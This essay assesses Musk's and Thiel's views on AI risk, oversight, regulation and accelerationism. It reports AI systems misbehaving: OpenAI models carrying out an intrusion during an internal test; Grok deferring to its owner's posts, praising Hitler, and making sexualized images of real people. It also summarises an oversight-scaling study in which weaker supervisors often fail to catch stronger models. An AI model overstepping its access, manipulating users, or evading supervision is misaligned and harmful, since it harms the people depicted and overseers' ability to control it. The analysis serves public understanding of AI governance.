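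Researchers can partly measure how well oversight works as the gap in ability between supervisor and AI grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues had weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones in four games, and scored both sides with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. They estimated how often oversight would succeed when the stronger side led by 400 points, a gap at which it would normally win about ten games for every one it lost. The supervisor succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only about 10% of the time when it had to find a flaw hidden in computer code, and the rates fell further as the supervised systems became stronger. Games are a crude model of the world, and real supervisors can combine many checks. Still, the results suggest that people can supervise something smarter than themselves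 only up to a point, and that success depends heavily on the task.

That supports a weaker conclusion than Musk's. If companies build systems far beyond human ability, give them wide powers and have nothing better than today's methods of control, humans will probably lose control. People can still affect each of these conditions, which Musk left out of his answer to Minton Beddoes.

Musk's own estimates also depend on a premise he seldom defends, that a superintelligence outside human control would usually treat people well. He thinks humans will probably lose control and that the outcome will probably be wonderful. If the chance of losing control is 90% and the chance of catastrophe is 10 to 20%, all of it resulting from that loss, an uncontrolled superintelligence would have to treat people well roughly 78 to 89% of the time.

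In 2023, Musk said that a "maximally curious" AI would spare humanity because humans are interesting. Fortune (2023) countered with a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer keeps five people alive to torture them forever. Scientists also find mice interesting, and they experiment on them. The chimpanzee comparison raises a similar problem for Musk. Humans are fascinated by chimpanzees and mostly wish them well, but chimpanzees are endangered because people wanted the forest for something else. To the extent that the comparison supports the claim that humans will lose control, it also casts doubt on the age of abundance.

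### Prophecy and salesmanship

Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, thinks the religious language is itself harmful. In *Tech Agnostic*, which he discussed with Tech Policy Press, he argues that technology has become the world's most powerful religion. He told The Christian Century that Musk is its "prophet-in-chief". Musk makes promises that used to belong to religion. He has promised abundance for everyone, and in a clip that opens WNYC Studios' *Salvation Through Technology?*, he suggests that people could upload their memories and download them into a new body or a robot.

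The more practical complaint is that describing superintelligence as a coming god makes it seem inevitable, when it is a product that a few companies are choosing to build. Asking whether they should build it then seems naive. Meghan O'Gieblyn, the guest on the WNYC program, grew up with a Calvinist theology in which God had settled everyone's destiny in advance, and Musk's recent remarks have some of that tone. "But even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't," he told Minton Beddoes. The Economist observed that his decision to be optimistic "conveniently serves his own interests."

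Musk's defenders can point out that he talked about demons in 2014, before OpenAI or xAI existed, when his only stakes in the field were investments in other people's companies. He asked for regulatory oversight in the same appearance, and calling a product a demon is a poor way to sell it. Mark Zuckerberg, who also builds AI, has mocked competitors who talk "as if they think they're creating God", according to the Center for Humane Technology, so evidently not everyone selling AI needs such language.

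The defense works for Musk's early images but not for his later claim of inevitability, which those images did not depend on. The point of his story about the man with the pentagram was that the man could have left the demon alone. Musk explains his change of mind by saying that he stayed out of AI for a long time, then helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and found that this had only accelerated the field. He concluded that "all roads lead to acceleration", and that he could be sad about it or "join the club."

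That is an honest account of how one man's efforts backfired, but it is weak evidence that governments could not slow AI down. Only a few companies, including Musk's, own data centers large enough to train the leading models. Musk himself does not seem fully convinced, since he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown two months after saying that nothing could stop AI.

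## Musk on who should control AI

Musk doubts that people will ultimately control a superintelligence, but someone still has to decide how companies build it. Since 2014 he has proposed a government agency, an independent referee and inspection by rival laboratories, and he has started a laboratory that he controls. His general view of government explains some of these choices.

### Voters and officials

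Musk made his fullest case about democracy in the Oval Office on February 11, 2025, while explaining the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the project he led to cut federal spending and staff. In Rev's transcript, *Trump and Musk on Federal Workforce*, he says that a large part of DOGE's purpose is "to restore democracy." He argued that democracy needs a "feedback loop from the people to the government," in which voters elect a president and a Congress, who then decide what happens. If unelected officials decide instead, he said, "we don't live in a democracy, we live in a bureaucracy." He called the bureaucracy an unconstitutional fourth branch of government that in many ways has more power than any elected representative.

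A good deal of evidence supports this. Americans elect only 537 federal officeholders, while the government employs more than two million civilians, and a new president can fill only about four thousand of those jobs. Agencies issue thousands of rules a year, many more than the laws Congress passes. A voter who hates one of those rules cannot vote against the person who wrote it. Musk also thought officials could spend badly without being wicked, because people complain when a payment stops but rarely when it arrives, so an official who wants to avoid trouble approves everything.

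Musk told reporters that people had voted for "major government reform" and were going to get it. On this view, the voters are right and officials are obstructing them, which is nearly the opposite of Thiel's complaint in 2009.

But elected politicians built most of the bureaucracy. Congress created the agencies, wrote the laws they enforce and votes on their budgets. It also protected officials' jobs, because presidents used to give them to supporters. If a president's adviser shuts down work that Congress has funded, he also breaks the feedback loop Musk wants between voters and government, since Musk included the House and Senate among those who should decide. When a reporter mentioned Senator Rand Paul's view that the cuts would need a vote in Congress, Trump said he didn't really know.

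Musk also overstated the mandate by saying a majority had voted for Trump, who won slightly less than half of the popular vote. Even a landslide would be weak evidence of what voters wanted for any particular agency, because they make one choice between two candidates but have opinions on hundreds of programs.

Nobody had elected Musk either. When a reporter asked whether he was policing himself, given his companies' federal contracts, he replied that DOGE published what it did and that people would quickly point out any conflict of interest. "Transparency is what builds trust, not simply somebody asserting trust," he said. That standard is sensible and applies equally well to companies that build AI.

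Musk's argument doesn't rule out regulating AI. Taken literally, it favors clear rules passed by a legislature over rules an agency writes for itself. A state law that spells out what developers must disclose would fit his argument fairly well, while a federal AI commission with broad discretion would fit it poorly. But Musk also wants fewer rules of every kind. He said in the same appearance that many regulations don't serve the public and that "we need to free the builders of America to build."

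Cutting the bureaucracy makes it harder for agencies to hire people who understand frontier models, and an agency can judge those models only if it has such people. In 2026 Musk said the job should be left to companies because officials lacked technical understanding.

### Musk's record on AI rules

In July 2017, three years after he first asked for oversight, Musk told the National Governors Association that AI was a rare case in which governments should regulate before anything went wrong. He proposed that an agency first find out what the companies were doing, and write rules only once it understood that work. That August he wrote on Twitter that nobody likes regulation, but that governments regulate cars, planes, food and drugs because they can endanger the public, and should regulate AI too. In 2020 he added that the rules should cover every organization developing advanced AI, including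 Tesla.

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helps run. The signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Musk had registered X.AI as a company in Nevada about two weeks earlier, so he clearly stood to gain if his competitors paused. But he had been giving the same warning for nine years, so self-interest is unlikely to be his only reason for signing. No major laboratory paused, and Musk announced xAI in July.

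That September Musk joined other technology executives at a closed Senate forum on AI and told reporters afterward that the industry needed a "referee." At a summit in Britain in November, he described an independent third party that could observe the leading companies and warn of danger. This was already less than he had asked for in 2017, because such a referee could not write rules.

In August 2024, Musk supported California's SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on infrastructure. Musk said that this was a tough call and would upset some people, but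 that California should probably pass the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering how people used them. SB 53, passed a year later, dropped the shutdown requirement.

SB 1047 would have applied to xAI, so Musk's support for it is the best evidence that he meant what he said about regulation. Since then, xAI has mostly opposed AI regulation in court.

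The first suit concerned AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data covering twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI called this a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, and complained of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard xAI's challenge on November 18 and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

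xAI does have an argument. The law doesn't say how detailed a summary must be, and one of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, nevertheless sided with the state. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argued that developers control nearly all the information about how their systems work, and that users need some of it to make informed choices. This is close to what Musk said about transparency in the Oval Office.

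In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a law that required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, for example in hiring. The company argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. xAI also said Colorado wanted to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, and Colorado's attorney general joined them in asking the court to suspend its deadlines.

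On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI Act before the original had taken effect. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) describes the new version as much narrower and mostly about transparency, and attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. xAI's suit was therefore one pressure among several. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

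The third state was Minnesota, which banned "nudification" tools that turn a photograph of someone into a realistic nude image, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect. The judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue. The judge also found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" toward the state. The judge didn't rule on whether the ban is constitutional, and xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Stan (2026) notes in *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US ‘nudify’ ban* that xAI was then also facing a class action over sexual images of children made with Grok.

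Musk can fairly answer that none of these three laws deals with the dangers he has warned about. A person can want a referee for superintelligence and still think a state's bias rules are foolish. xAI drew this distinction in 2025, when it signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI and rejected the others.

But if building a model is protected expression, a company could challenge almost any rule about how developers train models on the same grounds, including a safety rule like SB 1047. The suits also fit poorly with what Musk said about bureaucrats, because elected legislators passed all three laws and xAI asked judges with lifetime appointments to stop them. Suing is proper, since constitutional rights exist partly to limit majorities, but someone who relies on those rights has accepted that elected representatives should not always decide.

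### Review by rivals, or a wait set by law

By July 2026 Musk had moved from favoring government oversight of AI to favoring oversight by the AI companies themselves. In the *Economist* interview in which he predicted that humans would lose control, he proposed that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety. Each would also let the others examine a new model for a week or two before releasing it. The government would step in only if a company reported a problem and the developer wasn't working to fix it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported him as saying that "competitors can keep each other honest," whereas an official who isn't working at the frontier would find it hard to know whether a model was safe to release. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, he also wanted Chinese developers to take part and risks to be reported to both Washington and Beijing.

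The proposal has advantages. Rival companies already employ people who are good at making models misbehave, and they would be eager to find faults in a competitor's product. They could start immediately, as Musk wanted, without waiting for Congress. The proposal also goes beyond what the industry does now. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, share information about threats but don't show one another unreleased models. xAI isn't a member, but joining would be an easy way to begin the regular conversations Musk wants.

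The incentives are less reliable than Musk suggests. A company that expects its own model to be inspected next month has a reason to be lenient with the model it inspects this month. It could also exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor. Outsiders would struggle to tell an honest report from a lenient or exaggerated one, and the officials who would have to act on it are the people Musk considers unqualified to judge.

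Peer review is also inconsistent with xAI's position on secrecy. In the California case, xAI said that even a partial account of its data sources could help rivals, according to Popular AI. Under peer review, xAI would give those rivals the finished model for up to two weeks. Using a model doesn't reveal its data sources, but a competitor can learn a lot from its answers and even train another model on them. The companies would need strict rules about what inspectors may keep, and someone to enforce them.

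On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. One of his worries was that AI systems would soon improve themselves faster than companies could control them, according to Murphy (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Altman agreed that day. Musk replied only "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*).

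With those three words, Musk endorsed a slowdown in principle, but he did not commit xAI to anything, specify which training runs he would delay, or say whether he would accept a legal limit. Three days later, ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026) reported that he was again urging the big developers to test each other's models.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

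That is four to thirteen times as long as Musk's week or two, and the two delays also apply at different stages. Musk's comes before a company releases a model to the public. Amodei's comes before the company uses the model to build its successor, which can happen long before release or without one. A laboratory that kept its best system private and used it to build better ones would never trigger Musk's review. The review also would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI's models carried out during an internal test. If AI that improves AI is the main danger, Amodei's delay comes at the right stage.

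Sixty days is still a guess, and a legislature would have to define "much stronger" so that companies couldn't easily get around it. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter, Anthropic has so far imposed only a 14-day wait on itself, which is the upper end of Musk's range. With a long wait, countries that don't require one could also take the lead.

Dave Karpf, a political scientist who studies technology executives' manifestos, distrusts any plan that lets the industry set its own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. His objection applies even more to peer review, since Amodei's essays at least end by calling for laws. Earlier in the year Amodei, whose company competes with Musk's, had called for mandatory testing of frontier models, by analogy with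 cars, airplanes and drugs. Musk had used almost the same analogy in 2017 to argue for the kind of regulator Amodei was now requesting, but by 2026 he preferred to leave the government until last.

The two plans could work together. Rival companies, which have the expertise, could do the testing and send their findings to a public body that could delay a release, so the companies wouldn't make the final decision.

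### Merging with machines

Musk has three other answers to the danger, none of which requires a government. He helped found Neuralink in 2016 partly so that people could keep up with AI. He argues that people with phones are already part machine, but that the connection is very slow because they have to type or speak. An implant that reads and writes brain signals would remove that limit. The AI would then work as another layer of the mind and act on what people want, much as the thinking part of the brain serves older drives such as hunger.

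Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024, and early patients, who were paralyzed, learned to move a cursor and play games by thinking. This is wonderful for them, but the connection is still slow by Musk's standard. The company's first patient reached about eight bits per second at a cursor task, while ordinary speech conveys about 39.

Better electrodes may not help much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister reviewed measurements of tasks from typing to solving a Rubik's cube. They estimated that people think and act at roughly ten bits per second, even though their senses take in vastly more, and suggested that Musk might as well use a telephone. If their estimate is right, the bottleneck is in the brain, and a faster connection cannot remove it.

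The argument is weakest on control, because even if the engineering works, a fast connection between two minds doesn't settle which one is in charge. Connecting a chimpanzee's brain to a person's would not put the chimpanzee in control, and Musk expects the gap between people and AI to be wider. If the machine does nearly all of the thinking, people may contribute little more than approval. The connection also runs both ways, so an AI could use it to directly change what people want. And Musk expects AI to surpass humanity in about five years, which leaves very little time to test brain surgery on healthy people and offer it to billions.

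### An AI that seeks the truth

Musk gives the second answer for Grok. In April 2023 he told Tucker Carlson that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that tried to understand the universe. The examples of mice and chimpanzees weaken his hope that it would spare people because they are interesting, but his argument for truthfulness is stronger. He often illustrates it with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL's makers ordered it to take the astronauts to a mysterious object and also to keep the object secret from them, so it decided to deliver them dead. Musk concludes that an AI forced to lie may resolve the contradiction in some horrible way.

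Musk is right that honesty matters for safety. People can't supervise a system that misleads them about what it is doing, and a model trained to hide things on one subject may hide things on others. An honest AI would also be much easier to correct.

An AI trained to seek truth can still pursue a terrible goal, just as a poisoner can understand chemistry. An accurate picture of the universe doesn't give a machine the aim of keeping people alive, so someone has to add that aim separately. The training also depends on the developer's judgment of what is true, because it rewards the answers that the developer's staff or software mark as correct. In the Colorado case, xAI told the court that it built Grok to follow "only evidence and reason", without ideological bias, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026). If the company's idea of bias is itself biased, the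 training will make Grok more confident in the same mistakes.

### Building it first

Musk's last answer is to build powerful AI before others do, a reason he gave his staff in August 2026. The idea is at least as old as OpenAI. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

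A responsible company that gets well ahead in AI could use its lead to work on safety, refuse dangerous uses and set an example. This works only if the company is ahead and is then willing to slow down. xAI started in 2023, years after its main competitors, so it began without a lead to use in this way.

The larger difficulty is that everyone can reason this way about everyone else. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they distrusted Google. Several OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic because they wanted a more careful lab, and Musk started xAI because he no longer trusted OpenAI. The founders may all have been sincere, but each new company sped up the race. Musk has admitted that OpenAI did so, and he needs to explain why xAI will turn out differently.

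### What the OpenAI dispute shows about intentions

The simplest explanation would be that Musk has better intentions than his competitors and can't be removed, which would make his control of SpaceX a safety feature. But good intentions would also have to withstand financial and competitive pressure, and the owner would have to be able to make the AI carry them out. OpenAI's history is mostly relevant to the first condition, and Grok's to the second.

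In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that a nonprofit couldn't raise enough money to compete with Google, and discussed adding a for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board, and to be chief executive. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." He said the board would grow to perhaps twelve or sixteen people and his influence would shrink.

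His colleagues didn't believe this was enough. On September 20, 2017, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, emailed Musk on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. He wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control" over a human-level AI. Musk had said he didn't want such control, Sutskever wrote, but the negotiation had shown how important it was to him. They had founded OpenAI partly because they feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an AI dictatorship, so Sutskever argued that it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk answered that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying with the nonprofit.

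Sutskever objected to relying on Musk's choice when they could design something safer. His objection would have applied however good Musk's character or past behavior was. In the same email, he also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

In February 2018 Musk endorsed another route to control when he forwarded a suggestion that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use Tesla's money. He called this the only path that could hope to compete with Google. The others declined, and he left the board that month. In December he emailed them that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant next to Google without dramatic changes. Whatever his motives, Musk was wrong about what was necessary, since OpenAI released ChatGPT four years later.

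Musk later sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity, to which he had given $38 million, into a moneymaking business. He wanted the two men removed and the for-profit company dismantled, and the suit could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation (Ruwitch, 2026). The trial took three weeks. On May 18, 2026, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

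Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. He is right that the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. OpenAI's lawyers said he was trying to slow down a competitor, which he denied, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge told the court there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding about the dates, which may make an appeal difficult.

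The case counts against relying on intentions because, whichever man is right, the founders' stated intentions did not keep the project on course. In Musk's account, he chose his partners carefully, shared a written mission with them, and saw them abandon it once enough money was at stake. Altman's account is that Musk used the language of a mission to pursue control.

### Grok's record

Musk has had far more control over xAI than he ever had over OpenAI, so Grok is a better test of what an owner can do. In some of its failures, Grok's answers followed Musk's opinions, and in the rest it did things he presumably didn't want.

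In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI reversed the change, which it said an employee had made without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, such as ones about baseball. Musk has long promoted the claim that white South Africans face genocide. xAI again blamed an unauthorized change, and began publishing its system prompts so that outsiders could check them.

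Those explanations may be true, but they are not very reassuring. If an employee working in the middle of the night can change what millions of people read, the owner's good intentions don't determine the answers.

The clearest case came in July 2025, after the release of Grok 4. Simon Willison, a programmer, asked the model for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or the Palestinians, and watched it search X for Musk's posts before replying. Other users saw the same behavior on abortion and immigration. xAI explained that the model, when asked what it thought, had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for what xAI or Musk had said. Apparently nobody had told it to do this. The behavior is a bad sign for truth-seeking, because a system with that aim should look for evidence about the question rather than for Musk's opinion.

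Musk has also intervened openly in Grok's answers. In June 2025 he called one about political violence a "major fail" for repeating the traditional media, and promised to work on it. The New York Times later put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By July 11, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, especially those on government and the economy, though about a third had moved to the left. Some of the changes may have corrected a real bias, since many chatbots lean left, but Musk was deciding what counted as bias and Grok's users had no say.

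The worst failure came on July 8, 2025, when Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and drew attention to people's Jewish surnames. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) mentions the episode in its coverage of xAI's court case over bias rules. A few days before the episode, xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. The company apologized and said that faulty instructions, active for about 16 hours, had made Grok imitate extremist posts on X. Musk surely wanted only a chatbot that was less cautious about giving offense, but a few lines of text meant to achieve that led it to praise Hitler days before a major release. Making a superintelligence behave as its developers intend would be harder still.

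From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to undress real women and girls in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. Other companies had image tools that blocked such requests, so xAI could have prevented much of this. xAI first limited the feature to paying customers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. Within days X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

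## Where the two stand among accelerationists and techno-libertarians

Critics often call Thiel and Musk accelerationists, techno-libertarians or both. Accelerationists want faster technological and economic change, though they disagree about why. Techno-libertarians expect new technology to do more for freedom than elections or law. Each camp has its own texts, and Thiel has funded or praised several of their writers, while Musk has weaker ties to them. An investment, a preface or a phone call shows that two people have dealt with each other, but it is much weaker evidence that they agree, and people can also arrive at similar ideas without any contact.

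### Leaving the nation-state

*The Sovereign Individual* (Davidson and Rees-Mogg, 1997) made the most influential early argument that technology would let people escape their governments. James Dale Davidson was an American financier, and William Rees-Mogg had edited The Times of London. They argued that the size of governments depends on how profitable it is to use force. A factory owner can't hide the factory or carry it abroad, so industrial states could tax heavily and pay for mass armies. Once people hold their wealth as information and encrypted money, they can move it in seconds, and a government that threatens them collects much less revenue. Governments would have to compete for rich residents as hotels compete for guests. In a passage that WhoWhatWhy quotes, they predict that nation-states devoted to mass democracy "will splinter in tens of thousands of fragments."

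Money did become easier to move. But most people's wealth is still a house and a job, and a tax office can find both.

Thiel says he read the book just before starting PayPal, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The march of the sovereign individuals*. In his preface to the 2020 edition, he admits that the authors missed the rise of China, which had "crushed the city-state of Hong Kong," their model of a small, free jurisdiction.

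In the preface, Thiel also made an argument about AI that fits awkwardly with his later one. Libertarian economists have long held that no central planner can run an economy, because nobody could gather and process all the information that prices carry. Thiel wrote that AI might solve this problem and let a government control a whole economy, while strong cryptography would spread power among individuals. "If AI is communist, crypto is libertarian," he concluded. Anyone who believes this has a good reason to want limits on what governments do with AI, and some reason to be wary of AI itself.

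In a hostile review, *Sovereign Nonsense*, the economist Weyl (2022) calls *The Sovereign Individual* exceptionally influential in technology and little read elsewhere. The book's influence on Musk is hard to find. The historian Quinn Slobodian (2024) argues that SpaceX, which launches American satellites and whose Starlink service supports Ukraine's war effort, looks more like the traditional military-industrial complex than like a gifted elite breaking free of the state.

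Balaji Srinivasan, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, updated the idea in his 2022 book *The Network State*. In the chapter *On Network States*, he explains how to build a country starting online. A founder gathers people around a moral principle that outsiders reject, which can be as modest as "sugar bad." Members apply to join and pool their money to buy homes and offices in many countries. They record the community's population and income on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. If the community grows large enough, an existing government may recognize it as a state.

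Srinivasan contrasts ordinary democracy, in which 51% can outvote 49%, with what he calls "100% democracy," in which everyone has chosen to move in and can leave at any time. Members sign a contract that lets an administrator freeze their deposits or lock them out of buildings if they misbehave. He thinks consent makes even a powerful founder legitimate, just as people who buy a Ford don't need to care how Ford manages itself.

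Srinivasan admits an exception for Google, which most people outside China can't fully avoid, so they might want "some kind of say" in what it does. He treats this as an edge case, but it is central to AI because nobody could opt out of sharing a world with a superintelligence. By his own theory of consent, outsiders therefore have a claim to some say in how a company builds one.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, asked in *What do I think about network states?* (2022) whether the plan needed cryptocurrency at all. The Collective Intelligence Project's *We need network societies, not network states* makes a more basic objection, that a right to leave is worth little without somewhere better to go. Srinivasan expects the surrounding country to deal with violent criminals for a long time, which supports Slobodian's description of exit as "free-riding by another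 name."

In 2017 Thiel proposed Srinivasan to lead the Food and Drug Administration, according to America 2's *Decoding the "Network State"*. The proposal shows that Thiel had confidence in Srinivasan, but the job was inside the government that Srinivasan had been urging technologists to leave. Thiel has also invested in Pronomos Capital, Patri Friedman's fund for new cities.

Musk's nearest equivalents are his own projects, Starbase and a planned settlement on Mars. In May 2025 residents around SpaceX's launch site in Texas voted 212 to 6 to form a city called Starbase. It remains under Texas law and holds elections, although SpaceX employs most of its voters. In 2016 Musk suggested that settlers on Mars should vote directly on laws, and that repealing a law should take fewer votes than passing one. That government would be small and democratic, with no special role for a founder.

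### Neoreaction and Thiel's sentence

Neoreactionaries want to replace democracy with states run like companies. Curtis Yarvin, a programmer, worked out the design on *Unqualified Reservations*, a blog he began in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. The blog's archive describes him as widely credited with founding the movement. Nick Land, a British philosopher who had written since the 1990s about capitalism escaping human control, gave the movement its other name in his 2012 essay *The Dark Enlightenment*.

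Yarvin began by complaining that libertarians could not describe a world in which they win and stay winners. He argued that the people who run a state find it too valuable to give up, and that a constitution can't force them to obey it. He therefore proposed to keep the state and give it owners. In a passage Land quotes, Yarvin defines a state as "a business which owns a country." Investors trade its shares, each share carries one vote, and the shareholders elect a board that hires and fires managers. Residents are customers who cannot vote but may leave, so bad government costs the owners money.

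Yarvin wanted a "patchwork" of many such states. According to *Curtis Yarvin’s Plot Against America*, a secret board would choose each state's chief executive, who would be all-powerful except that the board could remove him. To prevent a coup, board members would hold cryptographic keys that could disable the state's weapons.

Yarvin's comparison with a business fails on the point most important to his argument. A company treats its customers decently partly because a court can punish it for robbing them, but no court has authority over a sovereign company. If its owners found they could earn more by keeping residents in than by pleasing them, they could close the border, as East Germany did when it was losing skilled workers. They would also have little reason to look after a disabled resident who costs more than he pays. Yarvin cites Singapore, Dubai and Hong Kong as examples of good undemocratic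 government, but Thiel's preface describes what happened to Hong Kong when a much larger state wanted control of it.

Land called the Cato Unbound discussion a "milestone" and quoted Thiel's sentence about freedom and democracy. d'Ancona writes that Land and Yarvin loved it. Land also added a reason missing from Thiel's 2009 essay, which he took from the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe. In Hoppe's argument, a king regards the country as his property and wants it to keep its value. An elected politician is a temporary caretaker, so he has reason to take what he can now, especially since his opponents may inherit whatever he leaves. Land concluded that democracy leads a whole society to consume at the expense of its future.

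Politicians often put off burdens until after the next election, but hereditary rule does not solve this problem. Philip II of Spain owned his realm in Hoppe's sense and still defaulted on its debts four times. Politicians also belong to parties that hope to govern again, and voters with houses and children have reasons to care about the future.

Much of Land's essay is about race, and he treats claims about inherited differences in intelligence as truths that respectable opinion has suppressed. Thiel's essay contains nothing like this. Land ends by looking toward a "bionic horizon" at which "a population becomes indistinguishable from its technology." He also thought China was the most promising place for modernity to restart, while Thiel sees Communist China as one of the main dangers of the century.

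Thiel's documented links are mostly with Yarvin. Founders Fund invested in Tlon, the company behind Yarvin's attempt to rebuild the internet around personal servers. *Seasteads governed as joint-stock corporations?*, from the Thiel-funded Seasteading Institute, discusses Yarvin's corporate republic and calls his world "strange" and "weird" but fascinating. Yarvin watched the 2016 election results with Thiel. Hope not Hate's *Silicon Valley’s Dark Enlightenment?* recounts that he afterward described Thiel as "fully enlightened."

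That was Yarvin's opinion of Thiel, and he had an interest in claiming a billionaire as a convert. Thiel told The Atlantic in 2023 that Yarvin's solution would not work and would end up like China under Xi Jinping or Russia under Vladimir Putin. e-flux's *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* calls Thiel the king and Yarvin and Land his knights. This image exaggerates the evidence, which shows that Thiel is a patron who likes Yarvin's criticism of democracy but rejects his proposed solution.

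Musk's clearest link to Yarvin is a July 2025 conversation in which he asked for advice on starting a third party, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Elon Musk consulted Curtis Yarvin, right-wing thinker, on third party* (2025), a reprinted New York Times story. A party has to win votes, so asking for this advice was hardly a step toward monarchy. Critics also point to a scenario Yarvin wrote in 2021, in which the master of "two groundbreaking companies" takes over the government with a crew of young outsiders. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings* says the scenario "eerily anticipated" DOGE. The likeness is striking, but it doesn't show that Musk read the scenario, and Yarvin complained that DOGE had taken too little power.

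Yarvin's views have also changed. Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* argues that he now reassures people about Trump by pointing to the safeguards in his old design, although Trump has adopted none of them. A politician who concentrates power in an executive can therefore resemble the recent Yarvin without adopting the shareholders, boards or patchwork of states from that design.

### The physics of effective accelerationism

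Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Its best-known founder posts as Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos, and Forbes identified him in 2023 as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. He published the movement's argument from physics in July 2022, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

The notes start from the Crooks fluctuation theorem. Roughly, it says that a process becomes exponentially less likely to run backward as it releases more heat into its surroundings. The physicist Jeremy England used related mathematics to suggest that matter with a steady supply of energy may arrange itself to absorb and release more of it, and that life may have started this way. Verdon extends the idea to evolution, intelligence, companies and capitalism, treating them all as one process for capturing and using energy. He says the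 universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does more of this, and that people should follow "the will of the universe."

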